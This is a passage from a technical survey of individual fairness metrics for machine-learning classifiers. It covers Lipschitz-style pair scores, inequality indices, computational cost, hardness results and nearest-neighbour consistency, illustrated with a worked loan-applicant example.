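where the sum runs over every pair with one member in each group. The groups have n₁ and n₂ members, f(x) is the prediction for x, and y and y′ are the true outcomes. The weight w is larger the closer those outcomes are. With yes-or-no outcomes, it can simply be 1 when they agree and 0 when they differ.

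Suppose A and C belong to one group, B, D and E belong to the other, and everyone except A would repay. The pairs that count are B–C, C–D and C–E, with gaps of 0.25, 0.05 and 0.30. The squared gaps sum to 0.155, and dividing by the six cross-group pairs gives a penalty of about 0.026. C–E contributes most, although the two applicants are far apart on the credit scale and easily satisfy the Lipschitz condition. A–C violates the condition but contributes nothing, because both applicants are in the same group.

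Berk and colleagues also define a group version of the penalty, which adds the weighted gaps before squaring. C's advantage over B then largely cancels C's disadvantage relative to D and E, and the penalty falls to about 0.0003. The individual version squares each gap before adding, which prevents this cancellation and makes it stricter than comparing averages.

Both versions are convex, meaning roughly that they are bowl-shaped, so a search can't get stuck at a low point that isn't the lowest. A training program can therefore add either one to its ordinary error term and find the best compromise efficiently. Berk and colleagues vary the weight on the penalty to measure how much accuracy a model loses for each gain in fairness on a given dataset. They used only a random subset of the cross-group pairs in their experiments.

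The penalty is reliable only if the outcomes it uses are. Lahoti and colleagues' warning about labels that contain past injustice applies to these outcomes. Lending has an additional problem, because a bank usually never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

### Indices of inequality

The generalised entropy index and its special case, the Theil index, often appear in lists of individual fairness measures, but they involve no comparison of similar people. Economists developed them to measure income inequality. Speicher and colleagues put "benefit" in place of income and define it as

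b = prediction − true outcome + 1,

with 1 for approval or repayment and 0 for refusal or default. An applicant who gets the right decision has a benefit of 1. Someone who gets a loan and would default has 2, and someone who would repay but is refused has 0. If μ is the mean benefit, the index for a chosen constant α (other than 0 or 1) is

(1/(nα(α − 1))) Σ [(b/μ)^α − 1].

Speicher and colleagues use α = 2 in their experiments. *Impacts of Individual Fairness on Group Fairness* (2022) includes the case α = 1, the Theil index, which is the average of (b/μ) ln(b/μ).

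In an example from Speicher and colleagues, five of ten people deserve approval. One classifier rejects two deserving people and approves two undeserving people, and another makes three mistakes of each kind. With α = 2, the index is 0.2 for the first classifier and 0.3 for the second. The Theil index is about 0.28 for the first and 0.42 for the second. When the two kinds of mistake are equally common, as they are here, the index with α = 2 is half the error rate.

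Pérez-Peralta and colleagues simplify the benefit to 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. If a is the share of correct decisions, the index is then (1/a − 1)/2. As an overall score, this version therefore contains no information beyond accuracy. An accuracy of 80 per cent always gives 0.125, no matter who suffers the errors.

The index does not use the similarity distance. Speicher and colleagues consider anonymity desirable, meaning that a score should depend only on how much benefit people get and not on who they are, and they point out that Dwork and colleagues' condition lacks it. But individual fairness has to depend at least on how alike people are. Suppose again that everyone except A would repay, and that the bank approves exactly the other four. The index is 0, a perfect score, although A and B are only 0.10 apart and receive opposite decisions, a pair ratio of 10. Speicher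 and colleagues could reply that B deserved the loan and A did not. That standard is coherent, but it is based on merit, judged afterwards, and it allows similar people to get very different outcomes.

The indices have an advantage over the pair scores because they divide exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them. In the ten-person example, the people belong to three groups, and differences between the groups' average benefits account for only 0.025 of the better classifier's total of 0.2. Speicher and colleagues prove that minimising the between-group part alone can increase inequality within groups enough to raise the total.

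### Evidence of unfairness

Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues distinguish mistakes from unfairness using the example of a rejected university applicant who studies elsewhere and graduates with distinction. The later success suggests that the university misjudged the applicant. If a friend from the same school got in with lower grades, that would be evidence of unfairness, because fairness concerns how one person fares compared with another.

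Ben-David and colleagues define their requirement for finite evidence precisely. There must be a fixed number k such that, whenever a classifier is unfair, some set of at most k people is enough to show it. If those people appear in another population and receive the same decisions, the verdict must still be "unfair".

The Lipschitz condition passes with k = 2, as B–C showed, but statistical parity fails for every k. Suppose a bank approves one of three applicants in one group and one of two in the other. The rates are unequal, but if one more person in the first group applies and is approved, they become equal. An individual therefore can't rely on a complaint about unequal rates, because a stranger's application could cancel it.

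Some definitions of individual fairness require comparing more than two people at a time. Ben-David and colleagues suggest a rule under which anyone whose features lie between those of approved people should be approved too. With p features, any violation can be proved using the refused person and at most p + 1 approved people who surround them, so p + 2 people are always enough.

Whether one of the scores above satisfies the test depends largely on its pass mark. "The largest pair ratio is above 1" satisfies it, but "more than 5 per cent of pairs violate" fails because adding enough new applicants who are treated consistently with one another will bring any share below 5 per cent. A 0.99 quantile and a mean excess with any tolerance above zero fail for the same reason. These scores can still help to rank imperfect classifiers, but an auditor who uses them should keep the list of violating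 pairs, since B can do nothing with an average. A measure can also pass the test without being a good one. An entropy index passes when the pass mark is zero, because two people with unequal benefits are enough to prove that it is above zero, but it takes no account of whether those people are similar. Ben-David and colleagues present their requirements as necessary but not sufficient.

They also require the evidence to identify who was mistreated. The Lipschitz condition does not do this, because it treats B and C symmetrically. Once the auditor adds that approval is better than refusal, A and B are mistreated and C is favoured. Plaintiffs need this information because they have to show that they were harmed. Anyone looking for discrimination needs it too. If A and B are from one group and C is from another, both groups appear in every violating pair, and only the direction of the difference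 in outcomes shows which group is treated worse.

A direction makes new scores possible. One is the share of people with a valid complaint, which is 2 out of 5 here. Ben-David and colleagues compare such a score to the cost of litigation if everyone had the evidence to sue. They also propose an edit distance, the smallest share of decisions that would have to change to make the classifier fair. For the five applicants it is 1 out of 5, and lowering C is the only single change that works.

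The share of people with a valid complaint and the edit distance can differ almost as much as possible. If 100 people are all similar and the bank approves one of them, 99 per cent have a valid complaint, but the edit distance is only 1 per cent, because refusing that person removes every violation. The share of violating pairs is 2 per cent. Refusing that person leaves them worse off without helping anyone else. A bank that tries to minimise the edit distance will tend to make repairs of this kind, which is a good reason not to use the edit distance as a target.

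One can also compare two classifiers without a score, by preferring one if every pair that violates under it also violates under the other. By this rule the bank's classifier is better than the supplier's replacement, because its violating pairs, A–C and B–C, are among the replacement's ten. But the rule doesn't account for the size of violations, and it can't rank many pairs of classifiers because each has violations the other lacks.

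### The classifier that refuses everyone

If the bank refuses all five applicants, every outcome distance is zero, so all four pair scores (the largest ratio, the quantile, the share and the mean excess) are zero, as is Berk and colleagues' penalty. Speicher and colleagues add a case in which a classifier's decisions are reversed. If A's approval probability becomes 0.80 and E's 0.20, and the others are reversed in the same way, all four pair scores stay the same, although the bank now favours the people least likely to repay.

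The usual reply is that the condition is only a constraint on the search for an accurate or useful classifier. If the bank wants to stay close to its present probabilities, it can lower C's probability by 0.15, the smallest total change that satisfies the condition. Refusing everyone would change the probabilities by a total of 2.30, so a search that takes usefulness into account would not choose it.

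Researchers disagree about whether refusing everyone is unfair or merely wrong. On Ben-David and colleagues' account, it cannot be unfair, because no applicant can point to anyone who did better. Fleisher rejects a similar defence, that the fault is one of justice or goodness rather than fairness. He argues that a definition of fairness that excludes the applicants' complaint in his college example is less useful for making machine learning ethical. In the loan example, an entropy index can give a result consistent with Fleisher's view. If everyone except A would repay, refusing all five gives an index of 2 with α = 2, the highest value possible for five people. But if all five would repay, everybody's benefit is zero, so the mean is zero and the index is undefined.

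A pair score should be reported with a second number, and overall accuracy is not always enough. If only 3 in 100 scholarship applicants qualify, a classifier that rejects everyone is correct 97 per cent of the time and has no violating pairs. The second number should be the share of qualified applicants whom the classifier rejects, which here is 100 per cent.

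## Why checking every pair becomes expensive

An exact pair score requires n predictions, one for each person, and n(n − 1)/2 similarity distances. The work per distance grows with the number of features. A Euclidean distance over 100 features takes about 300 operations, three for each feature. A Mahalanobis distance over the same features takes more than 10,000 if a program applies the formula directly, because the matrix K has 100 × 100 entries. The program can avoid most of this work by using K to convert each person's features into new coordinates once, then computing Euclidean distances.

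The figures in the table are calculated for 100 features, Euclidean distance and a processor that does ten billion operations a second. The Income dataset, which fairness researchers often use, consists of American census records.

| People | Pairs | Memory at 8 bytes per pair | Time to compute the distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 4 megabytes | 0.015 seconds |
| 30,162 (Income) | 454,858,041 | 3.6 gigabytes | 14 seconds |
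| 100,000 | 4,999,950,000 | 40 gigabytes | 2.5 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 499,999,500,000 | 4 terabytes | 4.2 hours |
| 10,000,000 | about 50 trillion | 400 terabytes | 17 days |

If the classifier needs a thousandth of a second per prediction, predictions for 1,000 people take one second, far longer than computing the distances between all pairs of them. Predictions for a million people take about 17 minutes, but computing the distances takes even longer.

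Memory is often the easier problem. A program can find the largest pair ratio, the share of violating pairs or the mean excess by computing one pair at a time, updating a running maximum or total, and discarding the distance. The 0.99 quantile needs more memory because a single-pass program has to keep the largest 1 per cent of the ratios. For a million people, that is five billion numbers, or 40 gigabytes.

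### What multiplies the cost

A bank that compares several candidate classifiers needs new outcome distances for each one. The similarity distances stay the same, so the bank can either store them, which takes 4 terabytes, or recompute them for each classifier.

Sometimes the similarity distances change too. Arcolezi and colleagues tested 14 settings of one anonymisation method and applied each to both the training and test records, so each setting changed people's features and the distances between them. They considered comparing every pair prohibitive for large datasets, so they compared each record with 100 others.

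Training takes even more computation. If the training objective includes a pair score, every update changes the outcome distances, so the program has to compare every pair again. With 10,000 updates on the Income dataset, it would make 4.5 trillion comparisons. Dwork and colleagues' linear program avoids repeated scoring, but it has a constraint for every pair.

Comparing only people from different groups still leaves many pairs to check. Bian and Luo put the number at n₀ × n₁, the product of the two group sizes. That is about half of all pairs when the groups are equal, and about 18 per cent when a minority makes up a tenth of the dataset. In both cases, doubling the dataset quadruples the work. Their measure needs two such sets of comparisons, one using true outcomes and one using predictions, and they devised an approximation, ApproxDist, to avoid this work.

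### Comparisons that are costly in themselves

Recommender systems, which suggest songs or films from people's past choices, show how much the work per pair affects running time. In *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026) timed fairness measures for seven recommenders on four datasets, one of music, one of videos and two of films. The datasets had between 1,523 and 3,514 test users, or 1.2 to 6.2 million pairs. Each user received ten recommendations, and the researchers scored each list by how well it matched choices the recommender had not seen.

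| Measure | Work for each pair of users | Time per recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Three envy measures | score each user's list as if the other had received it | 3.9 to 34 minutes |
| UF, an older similarity-based measure | compare each item on one list with each item on the other | 15 to 23 minutes |
| PUF, the new measure | multiply the users' similarity by the gap in their scores | 3 to 36 seconds |
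| Standard deviation and Gini index | none | at most 0.03 seconds |

Envy is the extra benefit a user would have got from somebody else's list. Measuring it means scoring other people's lists against each user's own choices. UF requires up to 100 item comparisons for two lists of ten, and each item is represented by a long record of who chose it. Rampisela and colleagues describe all four measures as taking more than four minutes, although the envy measures took about six seconds under four minutes on the music dataset.

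PUF (Pairwise User unFairness) multiplies the similarity of each pair of users by the gap in their scores, then averages the results over all pairs. Its program scores each user's list once and computes the similarities once per dataset, so each pair then needs only a subtraction and a multiplication. The slow scoring step therefore grows with the number of users, n, and only the quick arithmetic grows with n².

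The timings depended on more than the number of pairs. The film dataset had fewer pairs than the music dataset, but the envy measures took almost four times as long on it, probably because film users had made more choices for the program to check.

PUF measures something different from envy and UF, and often ranked the recommenders differently, so it is not a quicker way to compute either. Its running time also still grows with the square of the number of users. On the music dataset, one version took about 3 microseconds per pair, roughly a hundred times the figure assumed in the first table. At that rate, a million users would take 18 days.

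### Sums that don't need the pairs

The standard deviation took almost no time, yet it contains information about every pair. For approval probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

Σ (pᵢ − pⱼ)² over all pairs = n Σ pᵢ² − (Σ pᵢ)².

This follows from expanding each squared difference into pᵢ² + pⱼ² − 2pᵢpⱼ. Each person belongs to n − 1 pairs, so the squares add up to (n − 1) Σ pᵢ². The products 2pᵢpⱼ add up to (Σ pᵢ)² − Σ pᵢ². Subtracting the second sum from the first gives the right-hand side, and dividing that by n² gives the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation.

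For the five applicants, the probabilities sum to 2.30 and their squares sum to 1.295. The formula gives 5 × 1.295 − 2.30² = 1.185, which equals the sum of the ten squared differences. For a million people, a program needs one pass through the data and two running totals.

To compute the sum of absolute differences, on which the Gini index is based, the program first sorts the probabilities from lowest to highest. For n applicants, it then multiplies them in order by −(n − 1), −(n − 3) and so on up to n − 1, and adds the results. With five applicants, the multipliers are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, and the total is 3.00, the same as the sum of the ten gaps.

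The squared version also works between two groups, so it can speed up Berk and colleagues' penalty. When outcomes are yes or no and the weight is 1 for equal outcomes and 0 otherwise, the program can treat repayers and defaulters separately. If m₁ people in one group and m₂ in the other share an outcome, their squared gaps add up to

m₂ Σ f(x)² + m₁ Σ f(x′)² − 2 Σ f(x) Σ f(x′).

In the earlier example, C was the only repayer in one group, and B, D and E were the repayers in the other. The formula gives 3 × 0.25 + 1.005 − 2 × 0.50 × 1.60 = 0.155, which matches the sum over the three pairs. Berk and colleagues used a random subset of the pairs, which is unnecessary with these weights.

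None of these sums accounts for how similar two people's features are, but some similarity weights still allow a shortcut. Cosine similarity scales each person's list of features to length 1, multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the products. Because cosine similarity is a sum of products, PUF with this similarity splits into a separate sum for each item. A program can sort the users by score, then go through them once, keeping two running totals per item. On the music dataset, that takes one step per recorded choice after the sort, fewer than 71,355 in all, instead of checking 1.7 million pairs. Rampisela and colleagues also rescaled the similarities to run from 0 to 1, which requires finding the largest similarity of any pair. But if at least one pair of users has nothing in common, the rescaling multiplies every recommender's score by the same number and leaves their ranking unchanged.

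The largest pair ratio, the share of violating pairs and the mean excess do not split up like this, because each involves a maximum or a threshold that applies to one pair at a time.

### Sorting people on a line

On a single scale, such as the bank's credit scale, checking neighbours was enough to rule out violations. It is also enough to find the largest pair ratio. Sort the applicants by position, and let r be the largest ratio between neighbours. For any two applicants i and j,

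D(i, j) ≤ the sum of the outcome distances between neighbours from i to j

≤ r × the sum of the similarity distances between those neighbours = r × d(i, j).

The first line holds because going through intermediate people never shortens an outcome distance, and the final equality holds because gaps on a line add up. So no pair can have a ratio above r. For the five applicants, r is 2.5, the ratio for B and C. The program must also check that people at the same position have the same probability, because their ratio is infinite if they don't. Sorting a million people takes about 20 million comparisons, while checking every pair means checking 500 billion.

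Sorting also makes it possible to count the violating pairs. Subtract each applicant's position from their approval probability:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability minus position | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.10 |

If a later applicant has a higher number than an earlier one, the probability has risen by more than the position, so the pair is a violation. C's number is higher than A's and B's, which gives the two known violations. To find probabilities that fall too fast, the program adds position to probability and looks for decreases, but there are none here. A sorting program can count all such cases without listing them, and its work grows with n log n, only slightly faster than n.

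### People who are all equally far apart

These shortcuts fail for a general similarity distance. Suppose a judge places every pair of the five applicants 0.60 apart. All ten pairs then satisfy the condition, with A and E exactly at the limit. Now suppose the judge places B and D 0.20 apart and changes nothing else. The outcome distance between B and D is 0.30, which is 1.5 times their similarity distance, so they violate the condition.

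An auditor who looked at the other nine distances would see the same numbers in both cases. Sorting doesn't help, because the people can't be placed on a line where the distances add up, and checking only neighbours in the original order would miss B–D. When all distances are 0.60, the squared pair ratios sum to 1.185/0.36, or about 3.29, but this algebraic shortcut fails if one distance may differ, because the auditor has to find that pair to correct the total. Any pair with different probabilities could be the exception, so in general the auditor has to check all such pairs.

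This argument applies when the auditor can only get distances one at a time, such as by asking a human judge. Distances computed from features are more constrained. With p features, at most p + 1 people can all be the same straight-line distance apart, so two features allow only three such people. When there are few features, a program can use this constraint to rule out many comparisons at once. With hundreds of features, hundreds of people can all be equally far apart, and the advantage largely disappears.

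### What theory says about many dimensions

If the classifier either approves or refuses each person, the outcome distance is 1 between an approved person and a refused one, and 0 otherwise. The largest pair ratio is then 1 divided by the distance between the closest pair with one approved and one refused person, so finding it is a nearest-neighbour problem.

Computer scientists judge the difficulty of such problems by relating them to the orthogonal vectors problem. The task is to decide whether two lists, each containing n vectors of 0s and 1s, include a pair, one from each list, with no 1 in the same position. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (Zhou, 2026) gives an example in which (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) are such a pair, but (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) are not. The orthogonal vectors hypothesis, as stated in *Edit Distance Approximation* (2026), is that for every δ above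 zero, no algorithm solves the problem in about n^(2 − δ) steps once the length of the vectors reaches some fixed multiple of log₂ n. When n is a million, log₂ n is about 20.

A fast fairness audit would disprove this hypothesis. To show this, we treat each vector in the first list as an approved applicant and each vector in the second as a refused applicant, all with d features. We then change the features as follows.

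1. In each refused applicant's vector, swap the 0s and 1s.
2. Add d features. Each approved applicant gets as many 1s there as their original vector had, and refused applicants get only 0s.
3. Add another d features, with the roles of the two groups reversed.

The squared distance between an approved and a refused applicant is now d plus twice the number of positions where both original vectors have a 1. In Zhou's example it is 3 for the orthogonal pair and 5 for the other, so the pair ratios are about 0.58 and 0.45. If the Lipschitz condition allows a ratio of up to 0.5, a violating pair exists exactly when an orthogonal pair does. An audit that was always correct and took n^1.9 steps would therefore solve the orthogonal vectors problem in about the same time.

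Until October 2026, the main argument for the hypothesis came from satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The strong exponential time hypothesis held, roughly, that no algorithm does much better than trying all 2ᴺ choices for N variables as the formula's clauses get longer. Zhou explains the standard link to orthogonal vectors. The construction splits the variables into two halves and lists the 2^(N/2) choices for each half. Each choice becomes a vector with one position per clause, which holds 0 if the choice makes that clause true and 1 otherwise. If a vector from one half is orthogonal to a vector from the other, their two choices together make every clause true. An algorithm that solves orthogonal vectors in n^1.9 steps would therefore solve satisfiability in about 2^(0.95N) steps.

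OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the strong exponential time hypothesis that October, with algorithms that run faster than it allows for every fixed clause length. But the consequences of a false hypothesis may still be true, as Lance Fortnow pointed out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). In November, Chukhin's *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) reported that the orthogonal vectors hypothesis remained open and that the new algorithms were not known to refute it. For vectors of length c log n, the best known algorithm's running time has an exponent below 2 that approaches 2 as c grows.

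The hypothesis now has weaker support. Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, removed another basis for it, for vectors of moderate length. Zhou derives an n² barrier from a replacement assumption about a special family of formulas, but that assumption dates only from 2026. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, note that a related hypothesis about formulas with clauses of unlimited length is still open. If that related hypothesis is true, the same splitting argument rules out a large improvement on n², at least for very long vectors.

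Chukhin also proves limits that don't depend on any hypothesis. They apply to circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates, which can try every pair using three layers. Any three-layer circuit for orthogonal vectors needs a number of wires proportional to n², even when the vectors are only slightly longer than log₂ n. Circuits with more layers need nearly n² gates once the vectors are somewhat longer. Ordinary programs aren't restricted to the operations of these circuits, so a faster program could still exist.

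Decades of failed attempts to beat n² are also weaker evidence that it can't be done than they used to be. Another problem long thought to need about n² steps was 3SUM, which is to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Vassilevska Williams and Alman, 2026) gives an algorithm that takes about n^1.9992 steps. For a million numbers, this saves only about 1 per cent of the steps, before counting any overhead. A similar improvement for orthogonal vectors would matter a great deal to theorists but would hardly help an auditor.

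The hardness argument also concerns worst-case data and nearly exact answers. The conversion above produces squared distances of d and d + 2, which are hard to tell apart when d is large. *Finding the Farthest in High Dimensions* (2026) bases a similar result about the two points furthest apart on the orthogonal vectors hypothesis, and that result also needs finer accuracy as the number of points grows. An auditor who can accept a larger error may be able to avoid the n² running time even if the hypothesis is true.

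### When n² is affordable

Comparing every pair is reasonable for tens of thousands of people, and usually for 100,000, if the audit runs only once and the distance is quick to compute. Checking the Income dataset takes seconds at the assumed speed, and about 23 minutes if the program is a hundred times slower. In such cases, an approximation saves little time and no longer guarantees that the auditor has found every violation.

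A dataset of a million people is a borderline case. The auditor can check each pair independently, so dividing the work among 100 processors would reduce the time from 4.2 hours to about two and a half minutes. If the program is a hundred times slower, they would take 4.2 hours. That may be acceptable for a yearly audit of a lender, but not for a score that a training program computes after every update.

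When people supply the distances, checking every pair becomes impractical at much smaller dataset sizes. A judge who takes ten seconds per comparison would need almost 1,390 hours to compare every pair among 1,000 applicants.

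## Comparing each person only with near neighbours

Individual fairness is mainly about similar people, and most pairs in a large dataset aren't similar, so an auditor can try to save work by comparing each person with only the k people nearest to them, where k is a small number such as 5. The approach grew out of situation testing. To gather evidence of discrimination, investigators send a landlord or employer two applicants who differ only in a characteristic such as race, and see whether both get the same answer.

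In *k-NN as an Implementation of Situation Testing for Discrimination Discovery and Prevention*, Luong, Ruggieri and Turini (2011) applied the idea to past decisions. For each member of a protected group who was refused, they found the k most similar people inside the group and the k most similar people outside it, then compared the refusal rates of the two sets. Suppose A and B are women, C, D and E are men, and the bank approves everyone whose probability is 0.50 or more. With k = 1, B's nearest woman is A, whom the bank refused, and her nearest man is C, whom it approved. The gap between the two refusal rates is as large as possible, which suggests discrimination.

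In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) used a measure they called consistency, which ignores groups and measures only how far people's predictions differ from those of their neighbours. According to *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023), they chose the neighbours by Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences in each feature.

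### Consistency for the five applicants

AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit that IBM first released, computes consistency as

1 − (1/n) Σ |f(x) − average of f(z) over the k nearest neighbours z of x|,

where f(x) is the prediction for x and k is 5 unless the user changes it. The quantity between the bars is x's residual. A score of 1 means that everyone's prediction equals the average for their neighbours.

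*iFair* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2019) instead averages the absolute differences |f(x) − f(z)|, and *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (Maity, 2026) describes consistency the same way. The table gives both versions for the five applicants, with k = 2 and no one counted as their own neighbour. The last column averages each person's two pair ratios.

| Applicant | Two nearest | Neighbours' average probability | Residual | Average absolute difference | Average pair ratio |
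|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | 0.375 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 1.00 |
| B | A, C | 0.350 | 0.100 | 0.150 | 1.50 |
| C | A, B | 0.225 | 0.275 | 0.275 | 2.00 |
| D | C, E | 0.650 | 0.100 | 0.150 | 0.50 |
| E | C, D | 0.525 | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.67 |

The residuals average 0.185, so the AIF360 version gives 0.815. The absolute differences average 0.205, which gives 0.795.

Neither version is good at picking out the people in violating pairs. B belongs to the worst pair, B–C, but has one of the two smallest residuals. A's probability is below B's and C's is above it, so the differences partly cancel in the average. Taking absolute values first prevents the cancelling, but B's figure rises only to 0.150, still below the average for the five people.

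E's residual, by contrast, ties with C's as the largest, although none of E's pairs violates the Lipschitz condition. E's nearest neighbours are 0.30 and 0.60 away, so the condition allows E's probability to differ a good deal from theirs, but consistency doesn't adjust for distance. One of the scores that Arcolezi and colleagues use, "Similarity Fairness", multiplies each absolute difference by a similarity based on the inverse of the distance. If the similarity is exactly 1/d, each product is a pair ratio, and the last column of the table shows the result. B now has the second-highest figure and E the second-lowest, which agrees much better with the condition.

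An auditor should also check whether a program counts people among their own neighbours. Another toolkit, fairdo, uses the neighbour search in the Python library scikit-learn, which counts each person as their own neighbour if the program searches for the same people it has stored. If each applicant is compared with themselves and two others, instead of only the two others, every residual shrinks by a third and the score for the five applicants rises from 0.815 to 0.877.

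### Consistent with whom?

Comparing near neighbours can reveal when similar people get different outcomes, which group measures can miss. Lahoti and colleagues looked at a search for brand strategists on the German job site Xing in January 2017. The top ten results passed a group fairness test for gender. But the man who ranked first had scores of 146 for work experience and 57 for education, while a woman with scores of 123 and 56 ranked thirtieth.

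But a low consistency score doesn't always mean unfair treatment. In *Understanding Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Machine Learning Models*, Liu, Lee and Lim (2024) studied 870 university applicants. They used a language model, BERT, to turn each application into a list of 3,840 numbers, then used these lists to find each applicant's five nearest neighbours. The human assessors' final offers had a consistency of 0.60, while two machine learning models scored 0.75 and 0.78. Liu and colleagues conclude that such models treat similar applicants more consistently than people do.

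The comparison favours the models, because they predicted outcomes from the same numbers that defined the neighbours, while the assessors were judging the applicants themselves. The neighbours also appear to have been a poor guide, since a classifier that relied on the five nearest applicants was right 69 per cent of the time, against 83 per cent for the best model. If neighbours often differed in ways that mattered to the assessors, treating them differently may have been fair.

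### Finding the neighbours

Once a program has found each person's k nearest neighbours, it needs k × n comparisons to measure consistency for n people. For the 30,162 people in the Income dataset and k = 5, that is 150,810 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take almost 455 million. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues call consistency "less computationally demanding" than the Lipschitz condition, and Arcolezi and colleagues say that using neighbours reduces the complexity from O(n²) to O(kn). But k × n doesn't include finding the neighbours, which usually takes more computation than the comparisons.

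The simplest method, brute force, computes the distance from each person to everyone else and keeps the k shortest. For the Income dataset, this takes all 455 million distances, as many as the exact audit. Computing only consistency this way saves almost no work, because the same pass could also find the largest pair ratio, the share of violating pairs and the mean excess.

The search is worthwhile when the auditor can reuse the results. For example, a bank comparing 50 classifiers on the same features needs to find the neighbours only once.

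A search tree can avoid computing many of the distances. It splits the people in half at the middle value of one feature, splits each half by another feature, and continues until only a few people remain in each region. To find someone's neighbours, the program starts with the nearest people in that person's region, then skips any region that lies further away than these candidates. With two or three features it can skip nearly all the regions, and the search for a million people takes roughly 20 million steps, the same order of magnitude as sorting them on a line.

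With many features, the program can skip almost nothing. Suppose there are 100 unrelated features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. Even among a million people, a typical person's nearest neighbour is nearly 3 away. In a tree for a million people, about 20 splits lead to each region. A split in the middle of a feature is never more than 0.5 away from anyone, so by Pythagoras's theorem 20 splits on different features can put a region at most √(20 × 0.5²), or about 2.2, away. Every region is therefore closer than the nearest neighbour, and the program has to search them all. Real features are often related to one another, which makes the data behave as if it had fewer dimensions, so the program can usually skip more.

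Approximate methods are faster because they don't have to find every neighbour. One such method, locality-sensitive hashing, gives each person a code and compares only people with the same code. In one version, the program treats each person's features as an arrow from the origin, draws 20 random planes through the origin, and records which side of each plane the arrow is on. This record is the person's code. Two arrows at an angle θ are on the same side of a random plane with probability 1 − θ/180°, so a pair 10° apart gets the same code about 32 per cent of the time, and a pair 90° apart about once in a million.

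Repeating this with ten sets of planes gives the program ten chances to find each pair, and it finds about 98 per cent of the pairs that are 10° apart. If nearly all of the 500 billion pairs among a million people are about 90° apart, it compares only around 5 million of them. The auditor can use more sets to miss fewer close pairs, but this takes more computation.

Another approximate method uses a network that links each person to several near neighbours and a few distant people. To find x's nearest neighbours, the program starts somewhere in the network, moves to whichever linked person is closest to x, and repeats this until no link leads any closer. This is often fast and accurate, but the program can stop too early, so it isn't generally guaranteed to find the true neighbours. Programmers rarely write such searches themselves. Liu and colleagues, for example, used FAISS, a library for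 fast similarity search, for their neighbour-based classifier, although 870 applicants form only 378,015 pairs.

When an approximate search misses a neighbour, it returns somebody slightly further away instead. This seldom changes an average much, but the missed neighbour could belong to the worst pair in the dataset.

### Violations between people who aren't neighbours

Arcolezi and colleagues also use neighbours to estimate the largest pair ratio, taking the largest ratio between any person and one of that person's 100 nearest neighbours. Because this leaves out some pairs, the estimate can be lower than the true maximum but never higher. A value above 1 means that a violating pair exists, but a value of 1 or less does not rule out violations among the pairs left out. Comparing each person with more neighbours can only raise the estimate or leave it unchanged.

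For the five applicants, even k = 1 is enough, because C's nearest neighbour is B. But suppose six applicants are at 0.30 on the credit scale with an approval probability of 0.30, and six more are at 0.35 with a probability of 0.80. With k = 5, each person's neighbours are the other five people at the same position, so all residuals are zero and consistency is a perfect 1. Yet all 36 pairs with one member in each cluster violate the condition, with a pair ratio of 10. Sorting the applicants would reveal these violations, but sorting works only when people are compared on a single scale.

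Searching within a fixed distance instead of for a fixed number of neighbours removes this blind spot. With total variation and two outcomes, no outcome distance is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities in the dataset. For the original five applicants that gap is 0.60, so people who are 0.60 or more apart can't violate the condition, which rules out A–E, B–E and C–E. An exact search for all pairs closer than 0.60 finds every violation, so it also gives the exact share of violating pairs and the exact mean excess. But many people may be this close together, and with many features it is hard to find them without checking everyone.

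### Why anonymised data looked fairer

Arcolezi and colleagues tested their neighbour-based scores on Adult and ACSIncome, two sets of American census records, and on COMPAS. They trained classifiers on 80 per cent of each dataset, computed the scores on the rest, and averaged the results over 40 runs. One of their anonymisation methods, k-anonymity, blurs or removes records until each remaining record is identical to at least k − 1 others. This k is not the number of neighbours, which was always 100. They treated all features as potentially identifying, so the method could blur any of them.

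On the Adult data, the average similarity-weighted difference between neighbours fell almost to zero once each record had at least nine identical copies, but the largest ratio among neighbours tended to get worse when the groups of identical records had between 2 and 50 members. A third score, "Neighborhood Consistency Fairness", fell. Its formula counts the neighbours who receive the same prediction, so a lower value should mean less consistency, although Arcolezi and colleagues interpret the fall as an improvement. Unless their program counts disagreements instead, this result is evidence against their conclusion.

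Group fairness worsened at the same time. The classifier correctly identified different shares of high-earning men and high-earning women, and with groups of at least 100 identical records, the gap between those shares rose from 0.2 to nearly 0.8. The abstract's figure of "four orders of magnitude" does not match this roughly fourfold increase. A gap between two shares can't exceed 1, so it can grow ten-thousandfold only if it starts at 0.0001 or less.

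The average difference fell because anonymisation creates clusters of identical records, like those in the example with twelve applicants. Identical records get identical predictions, so the difference between them is zero, and they fill many of the places on each person's list of neighbours. That leaves fewer places for people from other clusters, whom a classifier can treat differently. At the strongest setting, each cluster had at least 100 records in the training data. The test data was a quarter of that size and used the same categories, so a typical cluster there would still have about 25 records or more. Arcolezi and colleagues warn that the better scores may not reflect real improvements in how people are treated, and recommend checking individual cases.

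### Small errors that swap neighbours

Much smaller changes to the data can also alter a neighbour-based score. Suppose the bank corrects C's position on the credit scale from 0.349 to 0.351 and leaves every probability unchanged. C's second neighbour is then D instead of A. C's residual drops from 0.275 to 0.100, and consistency rises from 0.815 to 0.850. The largest pair ratio hardly changes, from 1.68 to 1.66.

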